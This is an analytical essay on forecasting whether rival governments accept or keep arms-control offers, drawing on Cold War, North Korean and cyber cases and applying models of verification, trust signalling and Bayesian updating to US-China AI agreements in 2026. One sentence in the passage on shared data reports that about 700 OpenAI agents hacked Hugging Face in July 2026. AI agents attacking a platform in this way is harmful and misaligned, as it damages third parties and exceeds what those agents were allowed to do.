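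Specialists mostly expected this. Experts speaking in March 2026 in The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* saw little chance of bringing China into any such agreement in the short term, despite the planned summits. One of them, Tong Zhao, argued that American pressure on Venezuela, Iran and Greenland had reduced international pressure on China. Just before the Beijing summit, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) called an agreement on limits "highly unlikely" and predicted that the two men wouldn't even discuss China's build-up.

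They reached no such agreement, and it is unclear whether they discussed the subject. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he had raised denuclearisation and received "a very positive response". The Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit didn't mention nuclear arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

Five weeks after Mao Ning's refusal, China agreed to a dialogue with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear risks, in a declaration that Xi, Trump and Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November. The declaration gives no time frame, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi's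 statement left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. That could be the start of a change in China's position. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether he will cut 2,000 of his own, which sounds like the old condition. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the preconditions for formal disarmament talks among the three were still missing, according to Vedomosti.

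American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear risks in November 2023, but China later suspended those talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. China has also turned down calls for new agreements to announce missile launches in advance, yet it gave the United States and others notice of two missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out. A forecaster who concluded in October 2023 that China refuses nuclear cooperation would have been right about limits but proved wrong about talks within weeks. AI followed the same pattern in 2026.

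Kimmel thinks China is racing for nuclear parity because it doesn't want to negotiate while it is behind, and that it will treat AI the same way. If he is right, China's refusals could end once it has caught up, as the Soviet refusal to limit missile defences did.

### Agreements that one side broke

Some sceptics of AI agreements expect Beijing to accept them and then cheat. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China favours limits on AI because it knows American companies will obey them and its own won't. The paper compares this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and with the Soviet record on arms control, which it describes only in general terms.

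The worst case in the Soviet record is biological weapons. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but does not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards Moscow set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation at the centre of a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

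Anyone who forecast in 1971 that Moscow would accept a ban on biological weapons would have scored well. Someone who forecast Soviet compliance might have scored well too, because anyone resolving the question in 1978 would have found little public evidence of cheating. The treaty's terms may also explain why acceptance came easily. Washington gave up little by signing, since Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a Soviet government that intended to cheat could sign without much fear of being caught.

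North Korea's case is harder to classify. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon and let international inspectors monitor them. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, steps towards normal relations, and two power reactors targeted for 2003. The freeze held for eight years. In October 2002 American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

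People who blame Pyongyang point out that the Framework committed it to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea, which banned enrichment. Those who blame Washington more reply that the reactors were years behind schedule, that the oil often arrived late, and that the United States kept most of its sanctions until 2000. Both sides have their facts right. North Korea did pursue enrichment. American intelligence agencies later became less sure how far the work had got by 2002, but North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant in 2010. A question about whether Yongbyon would stay frozen until 2000 would have resolved Yes, but one about whether North Korea would stop pursuing nuclear weapons would have resolved No.

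The 2015 cyber agreement between the United States and China shows that an agreement can coincide with better behaviour for a while even if it eventually fails. During Xi's state visit that September, he and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The Obama administration had indicted five Chinese military officers for such hacking the year before and had been preparing sanctions. Nine months after the summit, the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years.

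The agreement can't explain the whole decline, because FireEye dated it from mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. Xi was then reorganising the military and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain. Some of the hackers may also have become harder to detect. By late 2018 an American intelligence official said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, and the Justice Department had charged two more alleged hackers. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither country trusts the other to judge what a hacker intended. That seems fair, but a government that wanted two or three years of reduced theft might still have been glad to make the offer.

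It is less clear that China broke a promise when it declined the American defence secretary's call during the 2023 balloon incident. The two militaries had agreed in 2008 to set up the line he used, the Defense Telephone Link, but Beijing hadn't clearly promised to answer it. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talking by shooting the balloon down. Beijing had also suspended several military dialogues and climate talks in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It thus seems to withhold contact when relations are bad, which is when a crisis line is most useful. The AI incident channel therefore needs separate forecasts for whether it will exist and whether anyone will use it in an emergency, and the second should probably be a good deal lower.

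The National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that published Dodge and Hochberg's article, is a committed critic of arms control. It argues in an occasional paper that Washington avoids confronting violations in order to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). Washington's conduct over North Korea in 2002 is a counterexample. Still, a rival's compliance depends partly on what it expects to happen if it cheats, so forecasting compliance also requires forecasting how the government that made the offer would respond to cheating.

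### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. His officials also had reason to want them on Soviet weapons, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war. American officials and scientists described the idea to the Soviets in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union adopted locks of its own.

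The United States never managed the same with China or Pakistan. In 1994, American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges on securing and monitoring nuclear material. These ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its arsenal, but not the locks. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. American officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025).

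RAND attributes the difference largely to earlier contact. American and Soviet experts already knew each other, whereas a lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan even though circumstances otherwise favoured it. This is plausible, but three cases can't establish it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the Soviets needed only the idea and could build the locks themselves, while Pakistan would have had to trust a foreign device inside its own bombs.

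Much of the reluctance in the cases of China and Pakistan was American, so it would be a mistake to record them as two rivals that refused. RAND expects similar reluctance over AI, since safety research can also make models more capable. In January 2025 it therefore suggested that Washington might do better to start with less technical subjects, including incident reporting. The two governments chose roughly that approach in September 2026.

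### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the most useful general explanation for these refusals. Governments spent about 2.2% of the world's output on their militaries in 2016, and Coe and Vaynman point out that two rivals could often save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why they don't, since a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look everywhere.

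Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can prevent a deal by revealing too much. A visit to check that a base has no banned missiles can also show how to attack it. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to reassure one side without making the other unsafe, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

Their model has two states. B may try to build a weapon, and A watches and can respond by attacking or by arming itself. Each attempt costs B an amount $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$, in which case A finds out. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability $\tau$. B has no reason to cheat secretly if

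$$\delta\left[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)\right]S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

Here $S$ is the total the two states save by having a deal, $G$ is B's gain from getting the weapon, and $\delta$ is the value of a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by ending the deal, and the right side is what it can expect to gain by cheating.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.95, $S$ is 2, $G$ is 10 and $k$ is 0.2. A needs to detect about 33% of failed attempts if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and about 87% if the chance is 20%.

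Sometimes spies and satellites are good enough for this, so the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, which raises $\tau$ but may also improve A's prospects in a war. If inspections improve those prospects too much, A will prefer to attack, and B will foresee this and refuse. In the same example, suppose the disputed benefits are worth 20, and a war without inspections would leave A with 13 and B with 5. If attempts succeed 10% of the time, the deal fails when inspections raise A's payoff from war above about 14.2. If attempts succeed 20% of the time, it fails above about 13.2. A weapon that B can build quickly is therefore hard to limit for two reasons, because A needs closer inspections and B can reveal less before A prefers to attack.

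History supports the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but they never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Negotiations on a freeze of nuclear forces failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. In the talks on medium-range missiles, the Americans gave up the idea of inspecting anywhere at any time and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

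For forecasters, the case of Iraq shows that a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it appears. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections, particularly of his palaces and of the security office that both concealed weapons programmes and protected him personally. American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons. He had suspended the programmes by 1996, but he still had reason to keep inspectors out, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

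Open Skies fits the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman don't discuss it by name. Aerial photographs would have shown American planners where to aim and how few long-range bombers Moscow had. China's refusals fit less well. A small arsenal depends more on concealment, so inspections would probably harm China's security more than the United States', but Beijing has mostly objected to the difference in size between the arsenals, before talks reached the question of inspections. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle.

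Vaynman has since written a book arguing that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. This would help explain the Gorbachev case, which the 2019 theory explains only in part.

A "deal" in the model means that neither side actually arms, so the Biological Weapons Convention, which Moscow signed and secretly ignored, doesn't count as one. The treaty is therefore not a counterexample, even though it banned something small, easily hidden and useful to civilians. The theory is about agreements that governments will keep, and is little help in predicting which ones they will sign.

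### Applying the theory to AI

AI looks difficult to limit under this theory. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because they aren't large objects that differ visibly from civilian ones. The same is true of AI models. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could find out more, but the building may also contain trade secrets, military work and the model itself, which a spy could copy.

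How much inspectors would have to see depends on the limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine three things that a government might want to check:

| What to check | How | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips are | Inspectors count them and install cameras, or the chips report their own location | The amount of computing power, and possibly only a rough location if the chips report it |
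| Whether a data centre is training a very large model | Repeat part of its declared work in a data centre that both sides trust | Code and data, if that data centre leaks |
| Whether a model's test results are genuine | Run agreed tests on hardware that hides the model from the testers | The model, if the hardware leaks |

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. For the second problem, one promising method limits how much data can pass between groups of chips, so a group can answer text questions but can't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to enter the building but wouldn't need to see any code. Most of the other methods needed years of more research when Scher and Thiergart wrote. If that research succeeds, verified limits should become more likely even if the two governments' feelings about each other don't change.

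Dodge and Hochberg dismiss all this, arguing that computing time, models and talent can't be inspected or capped because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. This is a good argument against limiting what people use models for, but a weaker one against limiting chips, which are physical objects made in a handful of factories. The strict export controls they prefer also require the United States to know where chips end up. They admit that smugglers evade the present controls, and smuggling would be a problem for a treaty too, since several small hidden data centres could train a model together.

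The theory fits AI badly, partly because its model treats power as the only benefit of arming, so both states gain by avoiding it. AI is also useful for medicine, business and other civilian purposes, and a limit would sacrifice some of that. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, treat this as a general dilemma in which states want to restrain a military technology without losing its civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that their model leaves out the harm a limit does to civilians. They give the example that the great powers could have made armies easier to limit in the 1930s by banning all mechanised vehicles, but the harm to civilians would have been enormous.

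The model also assumes that A finds out as soon as B succeeds. That assumption is reasonable for a country that wants to use a new weapon as a threat, but a government with a secret and very capable AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for research or hacking. Then the $\lambda$ on the left side of the formula disappears, and A has to rely entirely on detection. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of success, the share of attempts A needs to detect rises from 33% to about 39%.

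Cooperation on AI is also easier because an accident would hurt a government's own people first. A government might therefore limit dangerous AI development even if its rival didn't, and it would be less tempted to cheat on such a limit than on a missile limit. The theory also barely applies to talks, shared statements or alert channels, because none of them requires inspections. A forecaster who used it to predict that China would refuse the incident channel would have been misapplying it.

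### Why nobody can read a hit rate off this record

Only some of these cases come with a prediction that somebody made, or later claimed to have made, before the rival answered. Together with two from 2026 and the zero option, they fill a small table:

| | Rival refused | Rival accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted refusal | Baruch Plan (Acheson, recalled later); Open Skies (Eisenhower, recalled later); Chinese nuclear limits in May 2026 (Chatham House) | Zero option (American officials); AI incident channel (former Trump official, if the prediction covered it) |
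| Predicted acceptance | Chinese nuclear talks in August 2025 (Trump) | AI talks in May 2026 (optimistic analysts) |

The biological weapons, North Korean and cyber agreements would belong in the right-hand column, but the table has no rows for them because they lack dated predictions. The column also wouldn't show that the agreements later broke down. The locks for China and Pakistan don't fit anywhere in the table, because Washington never clearly offered them.

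The predictions were right in four of the seven cases, or 57%. That figure is almost no guide to how accurate experts are, because the seven cases were not chosen at random. Suppose experts predict that a rival will refuse each of 100 offers, and they are right about 90. A historian then writes a book that covers all ten surprise acceptances but only five of the 90 expected refusals. The experts were right in five of the book's 15 cases, or 33%, even though they were right about 90% of all the offers.

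Real history books probably do something like this, if less drastically. An expected refusal gets a short news report and perhaps a paragraph in a memoir. A reversal like Gorbachev's leads to a treaty, conferences and declassified files, and people who want their government to make an offer cite it for decades. Their opponents cite betrayals. Dodge and Hochberg mention Versailles and Soviet cheating, but few people write about agreements that work. The United States and Russia still carry out several Cold War nuclear risk-reduction measures, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations, even though New START has expired and Russia is at war in Ukraine.

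Other biases inflate the sceptics' apparent success. Officials sometimes make an offer because they expect a refusal and want credit for trying, and their prediction is then fairly likely to be right. When they expect a refusal and see no such benefit, they usually make no offer, so nobody learns whether they were wrong. People also misremember their predictions as matching what happened. Eisenhower may well have been sure in 1955 that Khrushchev would refuse, but if Khrushchev had accepted, Eisenhower might have remembered being hopeful.

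The score also depends on how cases are counted. China has refused nuclear arms talks at least four times since 2020, for much the same reason each time, so these refusals are closer to one repeated decision than to four separate ones. Counting them as four correct predictions of refusal would raise the table's score to seven out of ten.

Individual cases are still useful because they show that a rival can accept terms it rejected years earlier, or sign a ban while expanding the banned programme. They can't show how often either happens. To measure that, a researcher would have to list every offer that one government made to another over some period, without first looking at the replies, then find predictions written at the time and score acceptance and compliance separately. Even that list would omit offers that governments never made because their experts had told them it would be pointless.

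## Reading a rival's offers and signals

Forecasters can't learn from the historical record how often experts misjudge a rival, so the rival's current words and actions matter more. But these are easy to misread. Officials have dismissed real concessions and have also believed promises that leaders never intended to keep.

### Who made the offer

Reactive devaluation means valuing an offer less because an adversary made it. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a disarmament plan. The United States and the Soviet Union would immediately halve their long-range nuclear weapons, then abolish the rest over about fifteen years. This was close to what Gorbachev had actually proposed in January 1986. The researchers told some people that the plan was Reagan's, some that it was Gorbachev's, and others that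 it came from unnamed strategy analysts. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, describes how the answers differed:

| Supposed author | Thought the plan even-handed or good for the United States |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

Compared with naming the analysts, naming Reagan added 10 points and naming Gorbachev took away 36. Most of the gap therefore came from distrust of the rival rather than loyalty to the president.

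The pedestrians may still have been rational, since Gorbachev knew more than they did about Soviet forces and would presumably favour a plan that suited those forces. Their suspicion was also partly right, because the Soviet officers who drafted the real plan expected it to fail and thought it would make good propaganda.

The same researchers also studied Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its shares in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. The students read about two compromise plans, and the researchers told some that the university was about to adopt the first and others that it was about to adopt the second. Students tended to think less of whichever plan the university was offering. They might have reasoned that the university would offer what it could easily give up, but the effect seems to come partly from people wanting whatever the other side is withholding.

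The effect may lead an American analyst to undervalue a Chinese proposal. It may also lead Chinese officials to undervalue an American one, which makes them less likely to accept it. If so, the same terms should have a better chance of being accepted when both governments can present them as their own. The September incident channel fits this, because Washington and Beijing each published a text, although many other things could explain why China agreed.

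### Dulles and the bad-faith model

John Foster Dulles, Dwight Eisenhower's secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the best-known case of an official who wouldn't take conciliation at face value. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) argues that leaders act on their image of a situation rather than the situation itself. He coded several thousand remarks about the Soviet Union from Dulles's public statements according to whether they described it as hostile or friendly, strong or weak, successful or frustrated, and good or bad.

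When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. His view of whether it was good or bad hardly changed. Holsti later called this way of thinking the "inherent bad faith" model. Someone who thinks this way takes hostile acts as evidence of the rival's true character and friendly acts as evidence of weakness or trickery. In May 1956, when Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs.

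Dulles's public statements may exaggerate how rigid he was, since he was also trying to keep Congress and the allies alert. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Dulles and Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. In private, Dulles told colleagues that Soviet intentions were doubtless still bad, but that Soviet behaviour had improved and the Soviets might eventually become more civilised.

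Even if Dulles's explanation was correct, it did not support a forecast of refusal. Weakness that leads a government to make concessions often makes it more likely to sign an agreement too. That weakness is a better reason to worry about what happens after the rival recovers than to expect refusal.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 documents for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how officials judged a rival's long-term aims. It covers Britain facing Nazi Germany and the United States facing the Soviet Union under Carter and during Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on their own theories and on personal impressions of the rival's leaders, while intelligence agencies judged the rival's aims mostly by counting its weapons.

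Personal impressions of a rival leader can be badly wrong. In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." Some British ministers thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence. Chamberlain held to his view until Germany invaded Czechoslovakia the following March, breaking an assurance Hitler had given him in person.

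Reagan used the same method and got a better result. He held four summits with Gorbachev, came to like him, and said this was one reason he believed Soviet aims had changed. After he gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, some of them began to receive exit permits. This was a much smaller concession than withdrawing from Afghanistan, but it impressed Reagan too.

Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary, saw much of the same evidence and did not change his mind. Weinberger had himself called for the zero option in 1981, and in 1990 he wrote that Gorbachev had accepted "precisely the kind of treaty that the President had sought for seven years." But he wrote that neither this nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant Moscow had given up its aggressive plans. Carter's officials had disagreed similarly about hostile acts. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, still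 thought Moscow was merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan, while Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had seen earlier and smaller interventions as signs of expansion.

Military and intelligence agencies' estimates of a rival can be wrong or slow to change. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated, from the growth of the German army, that Germany wouldn't be ready for war before January 1942. The war began in September 1939, and the British military attaché in Berlin had predicted war for that autumn. American intelligence analysts treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their minds. Some of the American reasoning was also circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then used those estimates to infer intentions.

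Yarhi-Milo didn't try to establish who judged correctly, and three famous cases can't show whether leaders or agencies do better on average. All three also involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, so they are weak evidence about how the Chinese government judges American intentions.

A forecaster should probably treat a summit as evidence about both what a rival intends and what the leader meeting that rival will agree to. Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026. The impression he formed probably reveals little about China's intentions, but it may reveal quite a lot about what Trump will agree to. Intelligence agencies in both countries are probably counting chips and data centres. Those counts help estimate what a rival can do, but they are weak evidence of whether it wants an agreement on AI, because a government that wants one has nearly as much reason to build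 data centres as one that doesn't.

### When distrust is reasonable

Suspicion of a rival can be correct, so the cases of Dulles and Weinberger don't show that experts should trust rivals more. Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office and the most suspicious British official, was right about Hitler. By mid-1934 he had concluded, largely from German speeches and Hitler's own writings, that Germany meant to expand eastwards. A government with aggressive plans usually gains by hiding them, so a threat can be more informative than a reassurance, even though both are only words.

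Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, think distrust is nearly always the sensible policy because governments can rarely be confident of one another's intentions and guessing wrong is too dangerous. They think friendly gestures don't help much, because a peaceful government will only make gestures that are safe, and a hostile government will make those too.

Past conduct gives both sides further reasons for distrust. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft had mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The same problem recurred during the 2023 balloon incident, when a call went unanswered. China's compliance with its cyber pledge also faded within a few years. Beijing can point out that the United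 States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. These failures are better evidence of whether a state will keep an agreement than of whether it will accept one.

An angry reply isn't always a case of reactive devaluation. Beijing's complaint in September about Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown may have been a response to its terms, which included restricting China's chip purchases. Poe Zhao, the founder of the analysis site Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the foreign ministry was responding to how Amodei had framed the issue, and had taken no position on any particular way of slowing down. A forecaster who recorded the complaint as a refusal of joint limits would have been mistaken, because the proposal wasn't for joint limits alone.

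### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that would seriously disadvantage a government with no intention of cooperating, and would disadvantage a government that means to cooperate less. A summit banquet costs the host the same amount of money whether or not it means to cooperate, so the banquet is no evidence of the host's intentions.

Kydd (2000) turned this idea into a theory of how rivals build trust, and applied it to Gorbachev. In his model, two governments are each either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and neither knows which the other is. A trustworthy government would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it. An untrustworthy one would rather exploit it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with these payoffs:

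| Payoff to a government that is | Both cooperate | It exploits the other | Neither cooperates | The other exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Untrustworthy | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Let $t$ be the probability that the rival is trustworthy. If the two governments meet only once, and a trustworthy rival will cooperate, a trustworthy government expects a payoff of $2t - (1 - t)$ from cooperating and $t$ from refusing. It should cooperate only if $t$ is at least 50%. Two trustworthy governments that each estimate $t$ at 20% will both refuse, although both would have been better off cooperating.

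Kydd's solution is to start with something smaller. Suppose there is an earlier round in which every payoff is multiplied by $\alpha$, so that an $\alpha$ of 0.5 means the first round matters half as much as the second. What a government does in the first round can then show what kind of government it is, provided that $\alpha$ is neither too low nor too high:

1. An untrustworthy government that cooperates in the first round gives up $\alpha$, whatever its rival does. In return it gets a chance to exploit a trusting rival in the second round, worth $2t$ on average. It won't bother to pretend if $\alpha$ is more than $2t$.
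2. A trustworthy government that cooperates gains $\alpha$ if its rival is trustworthy and loses $\alpha$ if it isn't, for an average loss of $\alpha(1 - 2t)$ when $t$ is below 50%. In return it gets a chance of full cooperation in the second round, also worth $2t$. It will take the risk if $\alpha$ is less than $2t/(1 - 2t)$.

If each government thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is trustworthy, the first round has to matter between 40% and 67% as much as the second. Untrustworthy governments start pretending to be trustworthy if it matters less than that, and trustworthy ones are too afraid to cooperate if it matters more. Kydd's answer to the offensive realists is that these two limits never quite meet, however low trust falls, so in theory some first step always works.

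In practice the step may be very hard to find. With these payoffs and trust at 5%, the first round must be between 10% and 11.1% as important as the second. No diplomat can measure the importance of an AI agreement that precisely, and the two governments would probably disagree about it.

Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. Cooperation in the first round built trust, and it worked best when the stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But the effect was much smaller than in Kydd's model. Players remained quite uncertain even after the best signals, and pairs in which both were trustworthy often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also did more damage than in the model. Unlike governments, the players had no intelligence agencies or allies to consult. The results still suggest that a forecaster shouldn't expect one well-chosen gesture to transform relations, even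 if both governments are sincere.

Joining the AI incident channel probably falls below Kydd's range. A government gives up little by joining, and one that planned to stay silent in an emergency could join too. Allowing inspections of every large data centre is probably above the range, since even a sincere government might fear what the inspectors would learn. The most useful signals are likely to be in between, such as giving the rival test results that reveal a weakness in one's own models.

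### How far a signal should move the forecast

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. In odds form the rule is:

$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(U \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid U)}$$

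Here $W$ means the government is willing to accept the offer, $U$ means it is unwilling, and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the government is willing as if it is unwilling.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is willing to cooperate. If the rival then does something that a willing government is four times as likely to do as an unwilling one, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50%. A moving speech that both kinds of government would be equally likely to give has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would leave the forecast at 20%.

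The rule also applies when an expected signal doesn't arrive. Suppose a willing government has a 60% chance of sharing useful safety data by the end of March, and an unwilling one has a 15% chance. Sharing the data has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the forecast from 20% to 50%. If the government shares nothing by the end of March, the ratio is 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, and the forecast falls to about 11%. Before March, the forecaster sees a 24% chance that the data will be shared, and the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average 20%.

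A useful check on the bad-faith model is that if a rival's sharing data would raise the forecast of cooperation, its failure to share must lower it, and vice versa. Someone who treats conciliation as proof of weakness and takes hostility at face value will lower the forecast whatever the rival does, so the forecast should have been lower to begin with. An optimist who reads every friendly statement as progress and every unfriendly one as bargaining makes the same mistake in the other direction.

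Reactive devaluation can also lead a forecaster to count the same distrust twice. If the 20% already reflects distrust of Beijing, the forecaster shouldn't take off more just because the latest proposal came from Beijing.

### Current signals on AI

The table ranks recent acts by how hard they would be for a government to fake. The likelihood ratios apply to the earlier question of whether both governments will publish a commitment to notify each other of a defined type of AI incident. The ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

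| Act | Example | Cost to fake | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Xi on human control of AI, Trump on joint guardrails | Almost none | 1.1 |
| Safety guidance | China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Low | 1.2 |
| Who goes to talks | Bessent and He Lifeng leading the discussions in September | Low | 1.3 |
| Published test results | Five of ten leading Chinese developers, most leading American ones | Moderate | 1.5 |
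| Binding domestic rules | China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | High | 1.3 |
| Data shared with the rival | No public example | High, if the rival can check it | 4 |

Speeches commit a government to little, partly because they usually leave room for refusal. The Korea Times reported that in July Xi said AI must always remain under human control and, in the same remarks, opposed "overstretching the national security concept." A Chinese official could later cite the first statement to justify joining an agreement or the second to justify staying out. Trump's promise of guardrails and his refusal to put on brakes give American officials the same freedom.

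Guidance is a little harder for a government to issue, because officials have to write it and companies may start to expect enforcement. Under China's framework, developers should check a model's safety during training, but Zhao points out that no outside evaluator has an enforceable right to observe the training. In July, a Chinese standards committee also published a guide to using AI agents safely, and in September it consulted on another, but neither is mandatory.

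Who a government sends to the talks is a weaker signal of willingness to cooperate than it seems, because sending technical experts is easy and a government that only wanted to learn about its rival would send them too. What the delegates say may be more useful, as Sheehan argues, although it mostly shows how much work their government has done on a risk.

Companies risk embarrassment when they publish test results, but they choose which tests to report. Because companies publish most of these results, the results are evidence about a government's intentions mainly if the government requires or encourages publication.

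The table gives binding rules a lower ratio than test results, even though they cost Chinese companies much more than guidance does. China requires some providers of public AI services to undergo security assessments before launch, and regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. But Beijing wrote the early rules mainly to control information, which it would have wanted to do even if it never intended to cooperate with Washington. The rules are good evidence that China can enforce requirements on its own developers, so they would matter more in a forecast of whether it would comply with an agreement. They also have gaps, since releasing a model for anyone to download may not count as providing a service.

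In the United States, the outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI labs were only a proposal in September, and no federal rule required them. If Washington did require them, Chinese analysts would have somewhat better evidence that it was serious, because American companies would bear the cost. The requirement would also partly meet Yuyuan Tantian's condition for substantive talks. But like China's rules, it could be adopted for purely domestic reasons.

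Shared data may be the best signal of a rival's willingness to cooperate, but it is also the easiest to misread, because a government can hand over a large file of harmless results. The recipient learns more from an embarrassing disclosure it can check, such as an incident it has already detected by other means. In July 2026, a group of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Lim and Kok. If Washington told Beijing about a similar incident before the press reported it, Chinese officials would have good reason to raise their estimate of American willingness to cooperate. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack publicly, which is useful for safety but reveals little about what the US government would tell a rival.

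Multiplying all these ratios together would be a mistake, because the speeches, guidance, rules and tests may all exist because Beijing is worried about AI and wants to control it at home. Once a forecaster knows that, each further example adds little. The first five ratios multiply to about 3.3, which would raise a forecast from 20% to 46%. Treating the five as a single piece of evidence with a ratio of perhaps 1.5 would raise it to 27%.

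### What should lower the estimate

Reagan used a method that forecasters could copy. From 1987 he publicly named things Gorbachev could do to show that Soviet aims had changed, such as leaving Afghanistan and releasing certain dissidents, and then watched whether they happened. Naming the acts first made it harder to explain them away afterwards. It is just as useful to write down beforehand what would count against a rival. For an agreement on incident notices, the list might include:

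- A serious AI incident becomes public, and the responsible government turns out not to have used the channel. This would lower the chance of compliance most, but a government that won't use an informal channel is also less likely to publish a formal commitment.
- Officials meet several times and still can't name one type of incident that both would report.
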